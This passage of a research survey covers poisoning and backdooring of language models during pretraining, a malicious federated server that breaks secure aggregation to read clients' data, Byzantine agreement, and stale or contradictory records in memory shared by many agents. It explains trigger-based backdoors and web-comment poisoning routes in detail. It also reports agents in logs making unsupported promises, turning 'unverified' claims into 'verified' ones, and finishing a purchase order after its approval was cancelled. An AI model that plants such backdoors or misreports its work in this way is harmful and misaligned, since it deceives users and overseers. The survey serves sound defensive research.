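Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words and characters, to teach the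 model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for every size of model, while 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed on any of them. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

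The number is only roughly constant. In Anthropic's published results for 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last, and its final increase in perplexity was about half that of the larger models.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with other backdoors. They resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

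A likely reason is that the trigger is rare in clean text, which also protects backdoors in federated learning. Clean training weakened the German backdoor, but only slowly.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. They also don't know whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, requires more examples. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters. It also says that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

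The finding suggests that an attack on Wikipedia could be smaller but would still be demanding. If 6.5% of well-timed edits get into a snapshot, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned articles has to attempt about 3,850. Wikipedia's limits on editing would make that difficult from a few accounts.

General damage to a model depends on the share of poisoned data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with different shares ε of corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase was approximately Cε^a, where C and a varied with the model's size and the stage of training. They did not test backdoors, so their result doesn't contradict the near-constant count found for those attacks. It suggests that making a model worse at everything takes far more poisoned data than making it fail on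 a trigger.

### From a comment box to a trained model

Developers filter web text before they train on it, and Souly and colleagues added their poisoned documents after that stage. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would get through if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

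- 3.4% of pages in a large public web archive had comments;
- 71.9% of test comments were still there after software had extracted the page's text;
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality.

The product is 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training data. One who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if the developer's crawler visited them all. Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages rather than posting them on real sites, where spam protection might have blocked some. They also tested only one set of filters.

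Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. The rewriting removed gibberish poison, the type used in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, but about two-thirds of false or one-sided claims survived because they read like ordinary text.

Graf and colleagues then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data poisoned with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.001% of the training text was poisoned, the smallest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 3.0 percentage points and the largest model's by 11.2. This fits the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training text, because the largest model had trained on 20 times as much text and therefore 20 times as much poison. Similar amounts of poison sometimes had similar effects on models of different sizes. About 260,000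 poisoned tokens (words or parts of words) raised the smallest model's preference by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 raised that of a model eleven times its size by 11.1. Other pairs matched less well, and the experiment was not designed for this comparison.

Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. The largest model's shift fell to between 2 and 3 points, even when 0.1% of its original training text had been poisoned. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at that level. By contrast, Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived such training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A rare trigger may protect a backdoor here too. The attacker may then have to choose between gibberish, which lasts longer in the model but is easier to remove from the data, and a plausible claim, which survives the rewriting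 but fades during instruction training.

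## A server that sends different models to different clients

In federated learning, the server can deliberately send different models to different clients in the same training round. Robust aggregation rules don't prevent this, because they assume that whoever runs the aggregation is honest. Lee and colleagues state this assumption for their own method.

A server that sends clients different models is usually trying to obtain their private data rather than degrade the model. The mismatched copies let it bypass *secure aggregation*, the protocol meant to hide each client's update from the server.

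### Masks that cancel in the sum

A client's update can reveal the data used to compute it. In *gradient inversion*, an attacker searches for training examples that would have produced the update, and can recover close approximations of the client's data. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing individual ones. *DisAgg* (2026) credits Bonawitz and colleagues with the first practical version, in 2017.

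Each pair of clients i and j agrees on a secret seed s_ij and expands it into a long list of random numbers, G(s_ij), called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. If v_i is the update of client i, then client i sends

y_i = v_i + Σ_(j>i) G(s_ij) − Σ_(j<i) G(s_ji).

The table shows three clients and a single parameter.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
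|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +7, +2 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | −7, +6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | −2, −6 | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 12. In the real protocol, arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number, so a masked value reveals nothing about the update it hides.

If client 2 loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel, and the server has to recover them with the other clients' help. But if client 2 was only slow, the server could then strip the masks from its message when it arrived. To prevent this, each client adds another mask generated from a private seed, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains.

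According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol less than doubles communication. It tolerates up to a third of clients dropping out and remains secure if up to a third are malicious. The server's workload grows with the square of the number of clients, N, because every pair shares a mask. In a later version, each client shares masks with only a few others, so the workload grows as N log N.

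### Reading one update from the total

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can defeat secure aggregation without breaking any cryptography. Secure aggregation hides the clients' updates, but the clients compute them from a model the server sends, so the server can influence the updates that are summed.

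Suppose the server wants to learn client 3's update. It sends client 3 the real model and sends clients 1 and 2 a broken model that produces an update of zero on any data. Clients 1 and 2 mask their zeros and send them as usual. The masks cancel, and the total is 0 + 0 + 4 = 4, which is client 3's update.

A server can easily break a model in this way. Many neural networks use the function ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others. A layer computes ReLU(θx + b), where x is the layer's input and θ and b are parameters. If the server sets θ to 0 and b to −1, the output is zero for every x. Small changes to θ or b leave the output at zero, so training does not adjust them. In a simple ReLU network, disabling the first layer and setting the other b terms to zero or less suppresses nearly the whole update.

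The attack needs one more step in federated averaging, where clients return a trained model instead of a change to the model. Clients 1 and 2 return the broken model Θ̃ unaltered, so the total is 2Θ̃ + Θ_3, where Θ_3 is client 3's trained model. The server knows Θ̃, so it subtracts 2Θ̃ from the total to get Θ_3.

The attack works equally well with a million clients, because the server can predict every client's contribution except the target's. It takes one round per target, and the server can train honestly in the other rounds. Pasquini and colleagues ran gradient inversion on updates obtained this way and reconstructed images from two datasets.

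Clients 1 and 2 could detect the attack, because an update of exactly zero almost never occurs in honest training. If they then refused to take part, the server would have too few participants to unmask the total. Client 3 received a normal model, so it can't tell that anything is wrong.

### Testing for one picture

Pasquini and colleagues also designed an attack that is much harder to notice. An attacker can use it to answer a narrower question, such as whether the target's latest batch of training data contains a particular photograph.

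The server picks two parameters, about 0.0007% of the tested network. It trains the target's copy so that these two parameters receive an update only if the photograph is in the batch. In everyone else's copy, it disables only those two parameters. If the total update for the two parameters isn't zero, the photograph was probably in the target's batch.

Tests of the attack used a small image classifier and three datasets, with 50 target pictures for each set-up. The attack never missed a picture that was present. Its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 pictures and above 96% in the worst case.

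The researchers tested each batch once without the target picture and once with it, so an accuracy of 99% with no misses means false alarms on about 2% of the batches without it. If only one batch in 1,000 contained the picture, the server would get about 20 false alarms for every correct alarm. But the false alarms tended to come from similar pictures, so the server would still learn something about the client's data from them.

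A client can't reliably detect this attack by looking for zeros. Honest updates also contain zeros, and more of them as training goes on.

### Checking that everyone has the same model

One remedy is for clients to compare models before they send their updates. Each client signs a hash of the model it received, and the server passes the signed hashes to all the others. A client that sees two different hashes does not send its update. The signatures are necessary because clients can communicate only through the server, which could otherwise replace the hashes. The comparison adds a round of communication, which is a problem when many clients are phones that may go offline.

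Pasquini and colleagues' other remedy makes the masks depend on the model. Clients i and j replace G(s_ij) with F(s_ij, Θ), where Θ is the model each received. F produces random-looking numbers that change completely if either input changes. Two clients with the same model compute the same mask, so their masks cancel. In the attack on client 3, clients 1 and 2 would compute their masks from the broken model and client 3 from the real one. Client 3's masks would not cancel with theirs, and the remainder would hide the 4.

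Tying the masks to the model needs no extra round, but if one client trains on last round's model by mistake, even an honest server gets a useless total. Both remedies also require clients to know one another's genuine public keys.

Several later systems include a check of this kind. In *NOMAI* (2026), groups of participants verify that they have the same model before computing, and abort if they don't. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), users receive authentication codes for the model through several intermediate servers and stop if the codes differ. Aborting protects the data but also lets a malicious server halt training at any time.

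*Armadillo* (2025) uses a vote instead. Clients send hashes of their models to a group of helpers, who exclude any client whose hash differs from the majority's. In the three-client example, the majority holds the broken model, so the helpers would exclude client 3. This still protects client 3 because its update never enters the sum, but the round produces nothing useful.

A server can also give conflicting accounts of which clients took part. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) considers an aggregator that tries to obtain totals for two sets of clients that differ by only one client. Subtracting one total from the other would reveal that client's contribution. The protocol prevents this by sharing the work among several aggregators, of which fewer than a third may be dishonest. With four aggregators, one of them dishonest,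 unmasking a total requires at least two of the three honest ones. Unmasking both totals would require a separate pair for each, or four honest aggregators, so the attacker can unmask only one.

### Three participants and one traitor

The limit of one third comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which examines how a group can agree on an order when some members, possibly including the one who gives it, send conflicting messages.

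Suppose participant A tells B and C which version of a model to install. Honest participants must install the same version, and if A is honest, it must be the version A announced. B and C can tell each other what they heard, but nobody signs their messages.

In one case, A is honest and announces version 1, but C is a traitor and tells B that A announced version 2. B has to install version 1 because A is honest.

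In another case, A is the traitor and announces version 1 to B and version 2 to C. C truthfully reports to B that it heard version 2. B has now received the same messages as before, so it must again install version 1. By the same reasoning, C must follow what it heard from A and install version 2. The two honest participants therefore install different models, and no procedure can prevent this.

Adding a fourth participant, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said, and each installs the version that appears in most reports. If A is honest and one of the others lies, each honest participant has two true reports and one false one, and so installs the version A sent. If A is the traitor, the other three are honest and exchange the same three reports, so they all reach the same result.

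In general, agreement with m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 participants, so more than two thirds must be loyal. If 3m were enough, three participants could each simulate a third of the group and reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also proved that approximate agreement is no easier, so requiring only that the honest participants' models be close would not help.

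In their method for reaching agreement without signatures, participants relay reports about reports, so the number of messages rises steeply with the number of traitors. Agreeing on one announcement takes 9 messages with one traitor among four participants, 156 with two among seven, and 3,609 with three among ten.

### What signatures change

If A signs its announcements, B and C can show each other the signed messages they received. If A sent them different versions, both will then hold two conflicting messages with A's signature. They will know that A is the traitor and can follow a rule agreed in advance, such as keeping the old model. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' method works for any number of traitors.

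Exchanging signed model hashes works the same way. A hash is short regardless of the model's size, so the overhead comes mainly from the number of messages and the wait. If each of 1,000 clients needs the hash of every other, the server has to deliver 999,000 hashes per round.

A public log could reduce the risk of a server sending different models to different clients. The server would publish one signed hash for each round, and every client would compare it with the hash of the model it received, which takes 1,000 look-ups. But whoever runs the log could show different entries to different clients, so clients would still need some way to compare the entries they saw.

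To keep its data private, a client also has to check the log before sending anything. If it checks the next day, it will have proof that the server equivocated, but the server will already have the client's update.

### Learning without a server

Some groups, such as teams of robots, train a model without a central server. In the simplest method, *gossip*, participants average with their neighbours, as in consensus-based reinforcement learning. A Byzantine participant can send each neighbour a different update. This might push two neighbours' models in opposite directions, while each neighbour would receive only its own version of the update, which would look ordinary.

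*Robust gossip* replaces the plain average with a robust aggregation rule. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) proves that this can work in sparse networks, provided the weight of dishonest neighbours is low enough for the network's connectivity. In a fully connected network, the limit is again one third.

Robust gossip limits the harm from equivocation but doesn't detect it, because a node has no access to what its neighbours received. Each node has little to send, since a node with five neighbours sends five models per round however large the network is. But an attacker with few nodes overall could surround one victim and supply most of its updates.

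Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*, instead have all nodes agree on one set of updates in each round. Their system, DFL-C, is meant for groups such as sensors that must classify the same target in the same way. It works as follows:

1. Each node trains the current model and sends its update to every other node.
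2. Each node repeats to all the others what it received. An update can go forward only if N − F nodes repeat the same version, where N is the number of nodes and F the most that may be dishonest.
3. The nodes vote on which of these updates to include.
4. Each node combines the chosen updates by the same fixed rule, so all honest nodes get the same model.

With four nodes, one of them an equivocator, a version needs three matching repeats to go forward, so two versions would need six. Each of the three honest nodes repeats only one version, and the equivocator can repeat both, so there can be at most five repeats. Therefore, at most one version can go forward.

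DFL-C requires N ≥ 3F + 1 even though its messages are authenticated. Lamport and colleagues' solution with signatures assumes that participants can detect a missing message, but Li and colleagues allow messages to take any length of time. A node therefore can't distinguish a silent neighbour from a slow one and can wait for only N − F replies.

They compared DFL-C with BALANCE, an earlier method in which each node averages only the neighbours' models it finds acceptable. The table shows accuracy with ten nodes whose data differed strongly. The attackers trained on wrong labels.

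| Dataset | Attackers | DFL-C, all nodes | BALANCE, average | BALANCE, worst to best node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 69.4% | 63% | 47–74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 68.3% | 55% | 35–69% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 48.1% | 43% | 29–51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 45.7% | 36% | 19–48% |

Much of the spread between BALANCE's nodes is drift, because it existed before any attack. Agreeing on a common model mainly helped the nodes that were doing badly, and the best node under BALANCE did slightly better than the common model. The comparison also somewhat favours DFL-C, because its nodes drew on the whole group, while each BALANCE node drew on five neighbours.

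The number of messages each DFL-C node sends grows with the square of the number of nodes. Reaching agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small model, but seconds to tens of seconds for larger ones. Li and colleagues call this minimal compared with training time, which is true on their Raspberry Pi computers, where a round of training took one to four hours. On their GPU machines, a round took 3 to 10 seconds, so agreeing on a large model could take longer than training it. They tested at most 13 nodes.

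### When everyone agrees on a bad model

None of these methods checks whether the agreed model is any good. Similarly, Lamport and colleagues noted that when a sensor is faulty, their solution ensures that all processors use the same reading, even if that reading is meaningless.

Li and colleagues provide direct evidence from a version of DFL-C that kept the agreement step but replaced the trust scores, which weight each node's update by its quality and consistency, with plain averaging. This version handled equivocation nearly as well as the full system. It did clearly worse than the full system when attackers trained on wrong labels, and a backdoor had a much higher success rate in the first round. The agreement step does not stop an attacker who sends the same poisoned update to everyone.

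In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server trains a language model honestly with its clients, then plants a backdoor in the final version just before releasing it. If every client receives that version, their hashes match, so comparing hashes won't reveal the backdoor. Clients could instead compare the size of the last change to the model with the sizes of earlier changes. In a test with one poisoned model, the malicious change was two to three times as large as the earlier ones. A server that spread the backdoor over several rounds might keep each change within the normal range.

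### Updates that arrive late

All the checks so far assume that clients should hold the same model at the same time. *Asynchronous* federated learning drops this requirement so that fast clients don't have to wait for slow ones. The server changes the model as soon as any update arrives. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, write the rule as

w^(t+1) = w^t − η g_i^(t−τ_i),

where w^t is the current model, η the step size, and g_i^(t−τ_i) an update that client i computed from a model τ_i rounds old.

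In asynchronous training, clients hold different versions of the model by design, so different hashes aren't evidence of an attack, and masks tied to the model would not cancel. Pasquini and colleagues left open how to protect asynchronous training efficiently. Robust rules such as the median and Krum also can't be applied directly, because they compare many updates and the server receives one at a time.

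SecureAFL compares each update with the same client's previous one. It calculates

λ = ‖g_new − g_old‖ / ‖w_new − w_old‖,

where w_new and w_old are the models from which the client computed the two updates. A small change in the model should not cause a huge change in the update, so the server discards updates whose λ is out of line with past values. It then estimates what the missing clients would have sent and takes the median of the received and estimated updates. Gao and colleagues report that this was effective against ten poisoning attacks on five datasets.

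Their attackers poison training data or alter updates, but an attacker could also do harm by delaying an honest update. Suppose the best value of a parameter w is 5, the update is g = w − 5, and the learning rate η is 0.5. A client that trains when w = 0 computes g = −5. If the server applies this update at once, w rises to 2.5, which is closer to 5. If an attacker on the network holds the message until other clients have brought w to 5, the same update moves w to 7.5.

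SecureAFL's filter would probably let this update through. It calculates λ from the old model the client used, so an honest update gets a normal λ however late it arrives. The median of the estimated updates should still limit the damage. The server could also give less weight to old updates, but that would also reduce the influence of ordinary slow clients.

An attacker could exploit such a penalty. In DFL-C, a node loses 20% of its trust score in each round that its update misses the agreed set. If an attacker delayed an honest node's messages for five rounds in a row, the node's score would fall to 0.8⁵, or about a third, of its original value.

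## Stale and conflicting records in a memory shared by many agents

In asynchronous federated learning, an update from an honest participant can do harm by arriving late. Similarly, language-model agents that share a memory can act on outdated records. An agent can read a record, work on its task for a while, and then act on what it read after another agent has replaced the record. Every record may have been correct when it was written, whereas MINJA and similar attacks plant false ones.

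Slow generation makes stale and conflicting records more likely. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides an agent's operation into three phases: reading records, generating text and writing the result. Generation takes seconds to minutes, and other agents can write in the meantime. A database can lock the records a transaction uses until the transaction finishes, but locking them for minutes would keep other agents waiting.

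### An old price in a new summary

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent and sales agent share a memory that holds the price of a pump.

| Time | Purchasing agent | Sales agent | Price record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Reads the price | Reads the price | 100, version 7 |
| 5 s | Writes the new price | Drafts a quote | 120, version 8 |
| 20 s | | Sends a quote at 100 and saves the note "The pump currently costs 100" | 120, version 8 |

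The memory now contains two prices. A third agent may well believe the note, because it is the more recent of the two.

Khan calls this error *stale generation*. Agent i reads a record at time r_i and writes its own result at time w_i. Another agent j writes to the record that i read at time w_j. The error occurs if

r_i < w_j < w_i

and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote. In the example, 0 < 5 < 20 and 100 ≠ 120.

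The store can catch the error by checking the version numbers of the records that the agent read. The sales agent submits its note with a list of those records, here "price, version 7". The price is now at version 8, so the store rejects the note, and the agent has to read the price again and redo the work. Checking only the record being written would miss the error, because the note is new and has no earlier version to conflict with.

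An agent can also start from an accurate snapshot of the memory and still commit a result based on an old value. In Khan's counterexample, every value is current when the agent reads it, but one has changed by the time the agent writes. Databases often aim for *serialisability*, which requires the outcome to be the same as if the operations had run one at a time in some order. The pump example meets this requirement because the outcome is the same as if the sales agent had finished before the price changed. Khan's stricter rule requires that nothing the agent read has changed by the time it writes.

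The check protects the memory, but it doesn't help the customer if the agent has already sent the quote. The store would have to run it before any irreversible action. Agents that act without writing anything need the check too. One of the three systems Khan tested skips it when an operation writes nothing, and on one workload 3% of cases went undetected.

### Latest value or eventual agreement

A consistency model specifies when and in what order one agent's writes must become visible to the others. Under *linearisability*, one of the strictest models, every read that starts after a write finishes returns the value from that write or a newer one. Under *eventual consistency*, all copies become identical if writes stop, but the model sets no time limit for this, and a read may return an old value until the copies match.

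*Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) describes an agent's local memory at time t as reflecting the shared memory at some time t′ ≤ t. The lag t − t′ is always zero in a store where every read returns the latest write. In other stores, an operator can set a maximum lag. Delaying an update by a minute is therefore desynchronisation under a ten-second limit, but it may violate no guarantee in an eventually consistent store.

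Linearisability would not have prevented the wrong quote, because both agents did read the latest price at the start. It applies to single reads and writes, but the error arose in the 20 seconds between them.

A store with several copies can also be affected by broken connections. Suppose the memory has one copy in each of two data centres, and the link between them fails. The purchasing agent writes a new price of 120 to the first copy, and then the sales agent reads the price from the second copy. The second copy can't receive the update, so it can either return the old price of 100 or return nothing until the link recovers. While the network is split, no store can guarantee both that every read returns the latest write and that every request gets an answer. This result is called the *CAP theorem*, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance.

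An attacker who can cut the link can therefore cause either stale answers or an outage, depending on which the designer chose to accept. An old price may be better than no price, but for a record of who may approve payments, refusing to answer is probably safer, since the old version might still list an employee who has left.

Khan mentions PACELC, a refinement of the CAP theorem that adds the trade-off between consistency and speed when the network is working. A store that waits for every copy to confirm a write gives fresher answers but takes longer. All these models also assume that the copies follow the protocol; tolerating copies that send false information requires Byzantine agreement.

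### Merging copies that accepted different writes

A store that keeps accepting writes during a split has to combine the copies afterwards. *Conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs) are data structures that any two copies can merge automatically, without a central referee. The simplest is a set to which agents can only add entries. Merging copies X and Y gives their union, X ∪ Y. The result doesn't depend on the order of merging, because

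X ∪ Y = Y ∪ X and (X ∪ Y) ∪ Z = X ∪ (Y ∪ Z).

Merging the same copy twice changes nothing either, because X ∪ X = X. Any two copies that have received the same additions are therefore identical. Zaichyk points out that this depends on reliable delivery of every operation, so an attacker who keeps blocking some operations can prevent the copies from matching.

Identical copies can still contain contradictions. If one copy gained the sentence "The pump costs 120" during the split and the other gained "The pump costs 100", the merged set contains both. The merging software reports no conflict because the sentences are different strings, and a set can hold both.

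The designer could instead give the price a field that holds only one value and keep whichever value has the later timestamp. This removes the contradiction but may keep the wrong price. If the sales agent had copied its old price of 100 into the field at 20 seconds, it would have replaced the correct price of 120, recorded at 5 seconds. An attacker who can set false timestamps could make the field keep the attacker's value in every merge.

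A third approach is to check what an entry means before accepting it. In Zaichyk's system, agents propose structured statements, and each agent checks them against a shared *ontology*, a formal list of the kinds of things that exist and the rules they must obey. Under a rule that each product has one current price, the two pump sentences would conflict. In a simulated search-and-rescue operation with 250 agents, the local memories converged over more than 11,000 checked updates. Notes in ordinary language would first have to be converted into structured statements, and a conversion error could hide a contradiction or create one.

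*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, a preliminary report by IBM researchers (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), similarly argues that a memory fills up with duplicates, outdated advice and contradictions if it only adds entries. It proposes that the memory layer decide whether to add, merge, quarantine or reject each new entry, or let it replace an old one.

### From a missing definition to a checked hierarchy

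In March 2026, Yu, Ni and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that "multi-agent memory consistency has not been formally defined" and that nobody had a framework for detecting or classifying violations. In June, Khan published a framework with five levels, each of which rules out one more kind of error than the level below.

| Level | Additional error ruled out | Example |
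|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | |
| L1 | Stale generation | A quote uses a price that changed during drafting |
| L2 | Causal cascade | A delivery plan stays in force after the system rolls back the order behind it |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | An agent issues a payment and then a receipt, but the receipt goes out first |
| L4 | Phantom tool | An agent calls a tool that somebody removed while it was generating |

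Khan used Verus, a program that checks proofs about software, to verify 274 conditions. The proofs cover detectors for the four errors and a system at each level above L0 that prevents the errors it is meant to prevent. Khan chose the order of the levels for practical reasons and accepts that other orders would be equally valid. He says the errors are versions of problems long familiar from databases, and that the new part is the checked hierarchy for this kind of system.

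In a pilot with real language models, stale generation occurred at rates of 1%, 35% and 100% on three workloads. Khan designed the first and last workloads to give extreme results, so these figures don't show how common the error is in practice. An old value also doesn't always affect an agent's decision. Khan found that the share of flagged mismatches that changed a decision ranged from 0% for an agent that worked independently to 100% for one that assessed another's work.

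Checking for changes before each write prevented stale generation and used about 8% more tokens on one workload. Locking the records also prevented it, but cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At least one real application had a simpler, related error. Khan reproduced a bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one write silently overwrote another. This *lost update* would occur in the pump example if both agents changed the price record and the second agent's write erased the first agent's change.

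Yu, Ni and colleagues asked for rules about the order in which writes become visible and rules for reconciling records that conflict in meaning. The levels in Khan's hierarchy address only the first, mainly for a single store, with a separate proof for copies that show different values. Two contradictory sentences in different records can therefore satisfy every level, as long as nobody changed what their writers had read.

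### Four controls in a working service

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a commercial memory service, MemClaw, which serves many customers. Each customer, or *tenant*, can divide its agents into groups called fleets. The service has four controls:

- *scope* determines who may read a record: one agent, a fleet or the whole tenant;
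- *time* determines which version is current, and a newer record marks the one it contradicts as outdated;
- *provenance* records who wrote an entry and which earlier entries it came from;
- *propagation* governs how a record reaches other agents.

The scope control has a precise requirement. If a search by agent a returns a record w with scope s, then

auth(a, s, G) must be true,

where G is the tenant's policy and auth states whether the policy lets that agent see records of that scope.

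The researchers built both MemClaw and ArgusFleet, the program that tests it, so this is a company's evaluation of its own product. They acknowledge this, and they published the test logs and several unflattering results. They ran the tests on the live service on 30 May 2026.

| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Searches for records the agent may not see | 72 of 164 returned the record |
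| Scope | Searches for records the agent may see | 4 of 28 missed the record |
| Time | Contradictory pairs, both writes accepted | 90 of 90 resolved |
| Time | All contradictory pairs | 98 of 200 resolved |
| Provenance | Chains of four linked records | 50 of 50 traced to the right writers |
| Propagation | Searches by members of the writer's fleet | 117 of 120 found the new record |
| Propagation | Searches by agents outside the fleet | 0 of 80 found it |

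The scope test also found a fault in direct fetches, where an agent retrieves a record by its identifier instead of searching for it. MemClaw identified the agent correctly but checked only that it belonged to the right tenant, so an agent with a low trust level could fetch another fleet's record. The operators fixed this within a day, and in a re-test all 36 forbidden fetches failed.

The re-test covered only direct fetches, so it doesn't show whether searches still return 44% of forbidden records. In the propagation test, none of the 80 searches by outsiders found anything. Margalit and colleagues don't explain why the two tests differ so much.

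The contradiction detector worked whenever it received both records, but it often received only one. MemClaw first runs a filter that rejects near-duplicates, and a natural contradiction, such as "The pump costs 100" followed by "The pump costs 120", consists of two almost identical sentences. The filter rejected 206 of the 400 test writes before the detector could compare them. Some rejections happened because the test program varied its wording too little, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower. Margalit and colleagues suggest running the contradiction check first, or making the filter less strict for structured facts.

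The detector also misses some conflicts because it compares only facts stored as subject, property and value, and only for properties that the service treats as having a single value. An earlier version of the test used the property "deployment region", which the service didn't treat that way, so the detector silently skipped it. The detector could also miss the sales agent's note about the pump if nothing turned the sentence into a structured fact.

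After a write in the service's strictest mode, another agent's first search found the new record every time, with a median delay of 0.83 seconds, but the test covered only eight records, one at a time. The writing agent waited longer, as PACELC's trade-off between consistency and latency would suggest. The median write took 1.8 seconds, and the slowest 1% took over 19 seconds when many agents were writing. An earlier version of the study reported a search delay of tens of seconds, but most of that was the test program waiting its turn to search.

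The perfect provenance score shows only that MemClaw correctly stored and returned the links from each new record to its source, which the test program supplied. An agent would have to report its sources just as reliably, and the test doesn't cover that. If the sales agent had linked its note to version 7 of the price, an operator could find and withdraw the note after the price changed. There is little research on this kind of repair. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from errors.

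### Mix-ups without an attacker

Shared memories can mix up users' information even without an attack. Lin and colleagues' MemLeak study traced leaks between users to searches over a pooled memory that returned other users' entries. In experiments with simulated users, any one of three measures could block the leak: dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner, or checking the owner of each entry the search returned.

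The MemClaw result of 72 in 164 roughly indicates how often such mixing can happen when a scope filter fails, although it concerns fleets of agents rather than individual users. The rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because each test query repeated the text of the restricted record, which made that record more likely to be retrieved.

Agents can also act wrongly when the memory is correct and reaches the agents that need it. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that receives notice of a cancelled approval and completes the order anyway. For the study, reviewers examined 360 logs of agents at work, with no attack involved. In 43 (12%), an agent had broken a duty set by its task, and another 29 logs were unclear. A third of the logs came from a collection that contained only failed tasks, so the rate for agents in general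 may be lower.

Most of the violations involved unjustified claims rather than old data. In 29 of the 43 logs, an agent made an unsupported assumption, for example by promising delivery after a stock check had failed. In eight, a claim became more certain as agents passed it on, for example by changing from "unverified" to "verified". A version check would catch neither problem, because both can happen without any change to the records.

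Investigators often can't reconstruct such errors from the memory alone. The same study used 398 pairs of runs in which one agent had done its duty and the other had not. The researchers removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether the agent had received a message or whether a repair had lasted. The two runs then looked identical in 328 pairs, and restoring the evidence made them distinguishable again in 321 of those. A record of the new price therefore doesn't show whether the sales agent ignored the update or never received it.

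### Delaying, racing and replaying

An attacker can cause the same errors by controlling when records arrive. The pump example needs only a 20-second gap between reading and writing. An attacker on the network could widen it by holding back the new price. An attacker without such access could perhaps give the sales agent a long document to read after it looks up the price, which would lengthen the generation phase.

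An attacker who can write to the memory can also exploit the timing of writes. MemClaw treats the newer of two contradictory records as current, so the attacker can benefit from writing after an honest agent. Writing first may also help, because the duplicate filter might then reject the honest agent's correction. That agent would get an error message that a similar record exists, and it might conclude that its fact was already stored.

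In a *replay*, the attacker saves a genuine record and submits it again after it has gone out of date. If the store treats this as a new write, the outdated record becomes the latest one. The signature is genuine, as in the freeze attack on vehicle updates. One defence is to sign the version number along with the text and have each agent refuse any version lower than one it has already seen. A new agent has seen no versions, so it also needs a recent signed statement of which version is current.

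The evidence for these attacks is uneven. Lost updates and stale generation are well documented as accidents, in the deer-flow bug and in Khan's pilot. Khan also ran small test programs with timing chosen to trigger the errors that levels L2 to L4 rule out. The errors occurred in all 1,000 runs without protection and in none of the 1,000 with it. This comes close to demonstrating racing, but Khan set the timing directly, and an attacker would have to bring it about. Neither Khan's pilot nor the MemClaw tests included an attacker who replayed old records, and the replay described here is inferred from how such stores work.

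Researchers have listed more threats than they have demonstrated. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) catalogues 193 threats and includes a category for timing and monitoring. A generative AI model proposed about 1,700 candidate threats from descriptions of agent systems, and an expert reviewed them. The researchers were still checking individual threats against the literature when they published, so an entry in the catalogue doesn't by itself show that anyone has carried out the attack.

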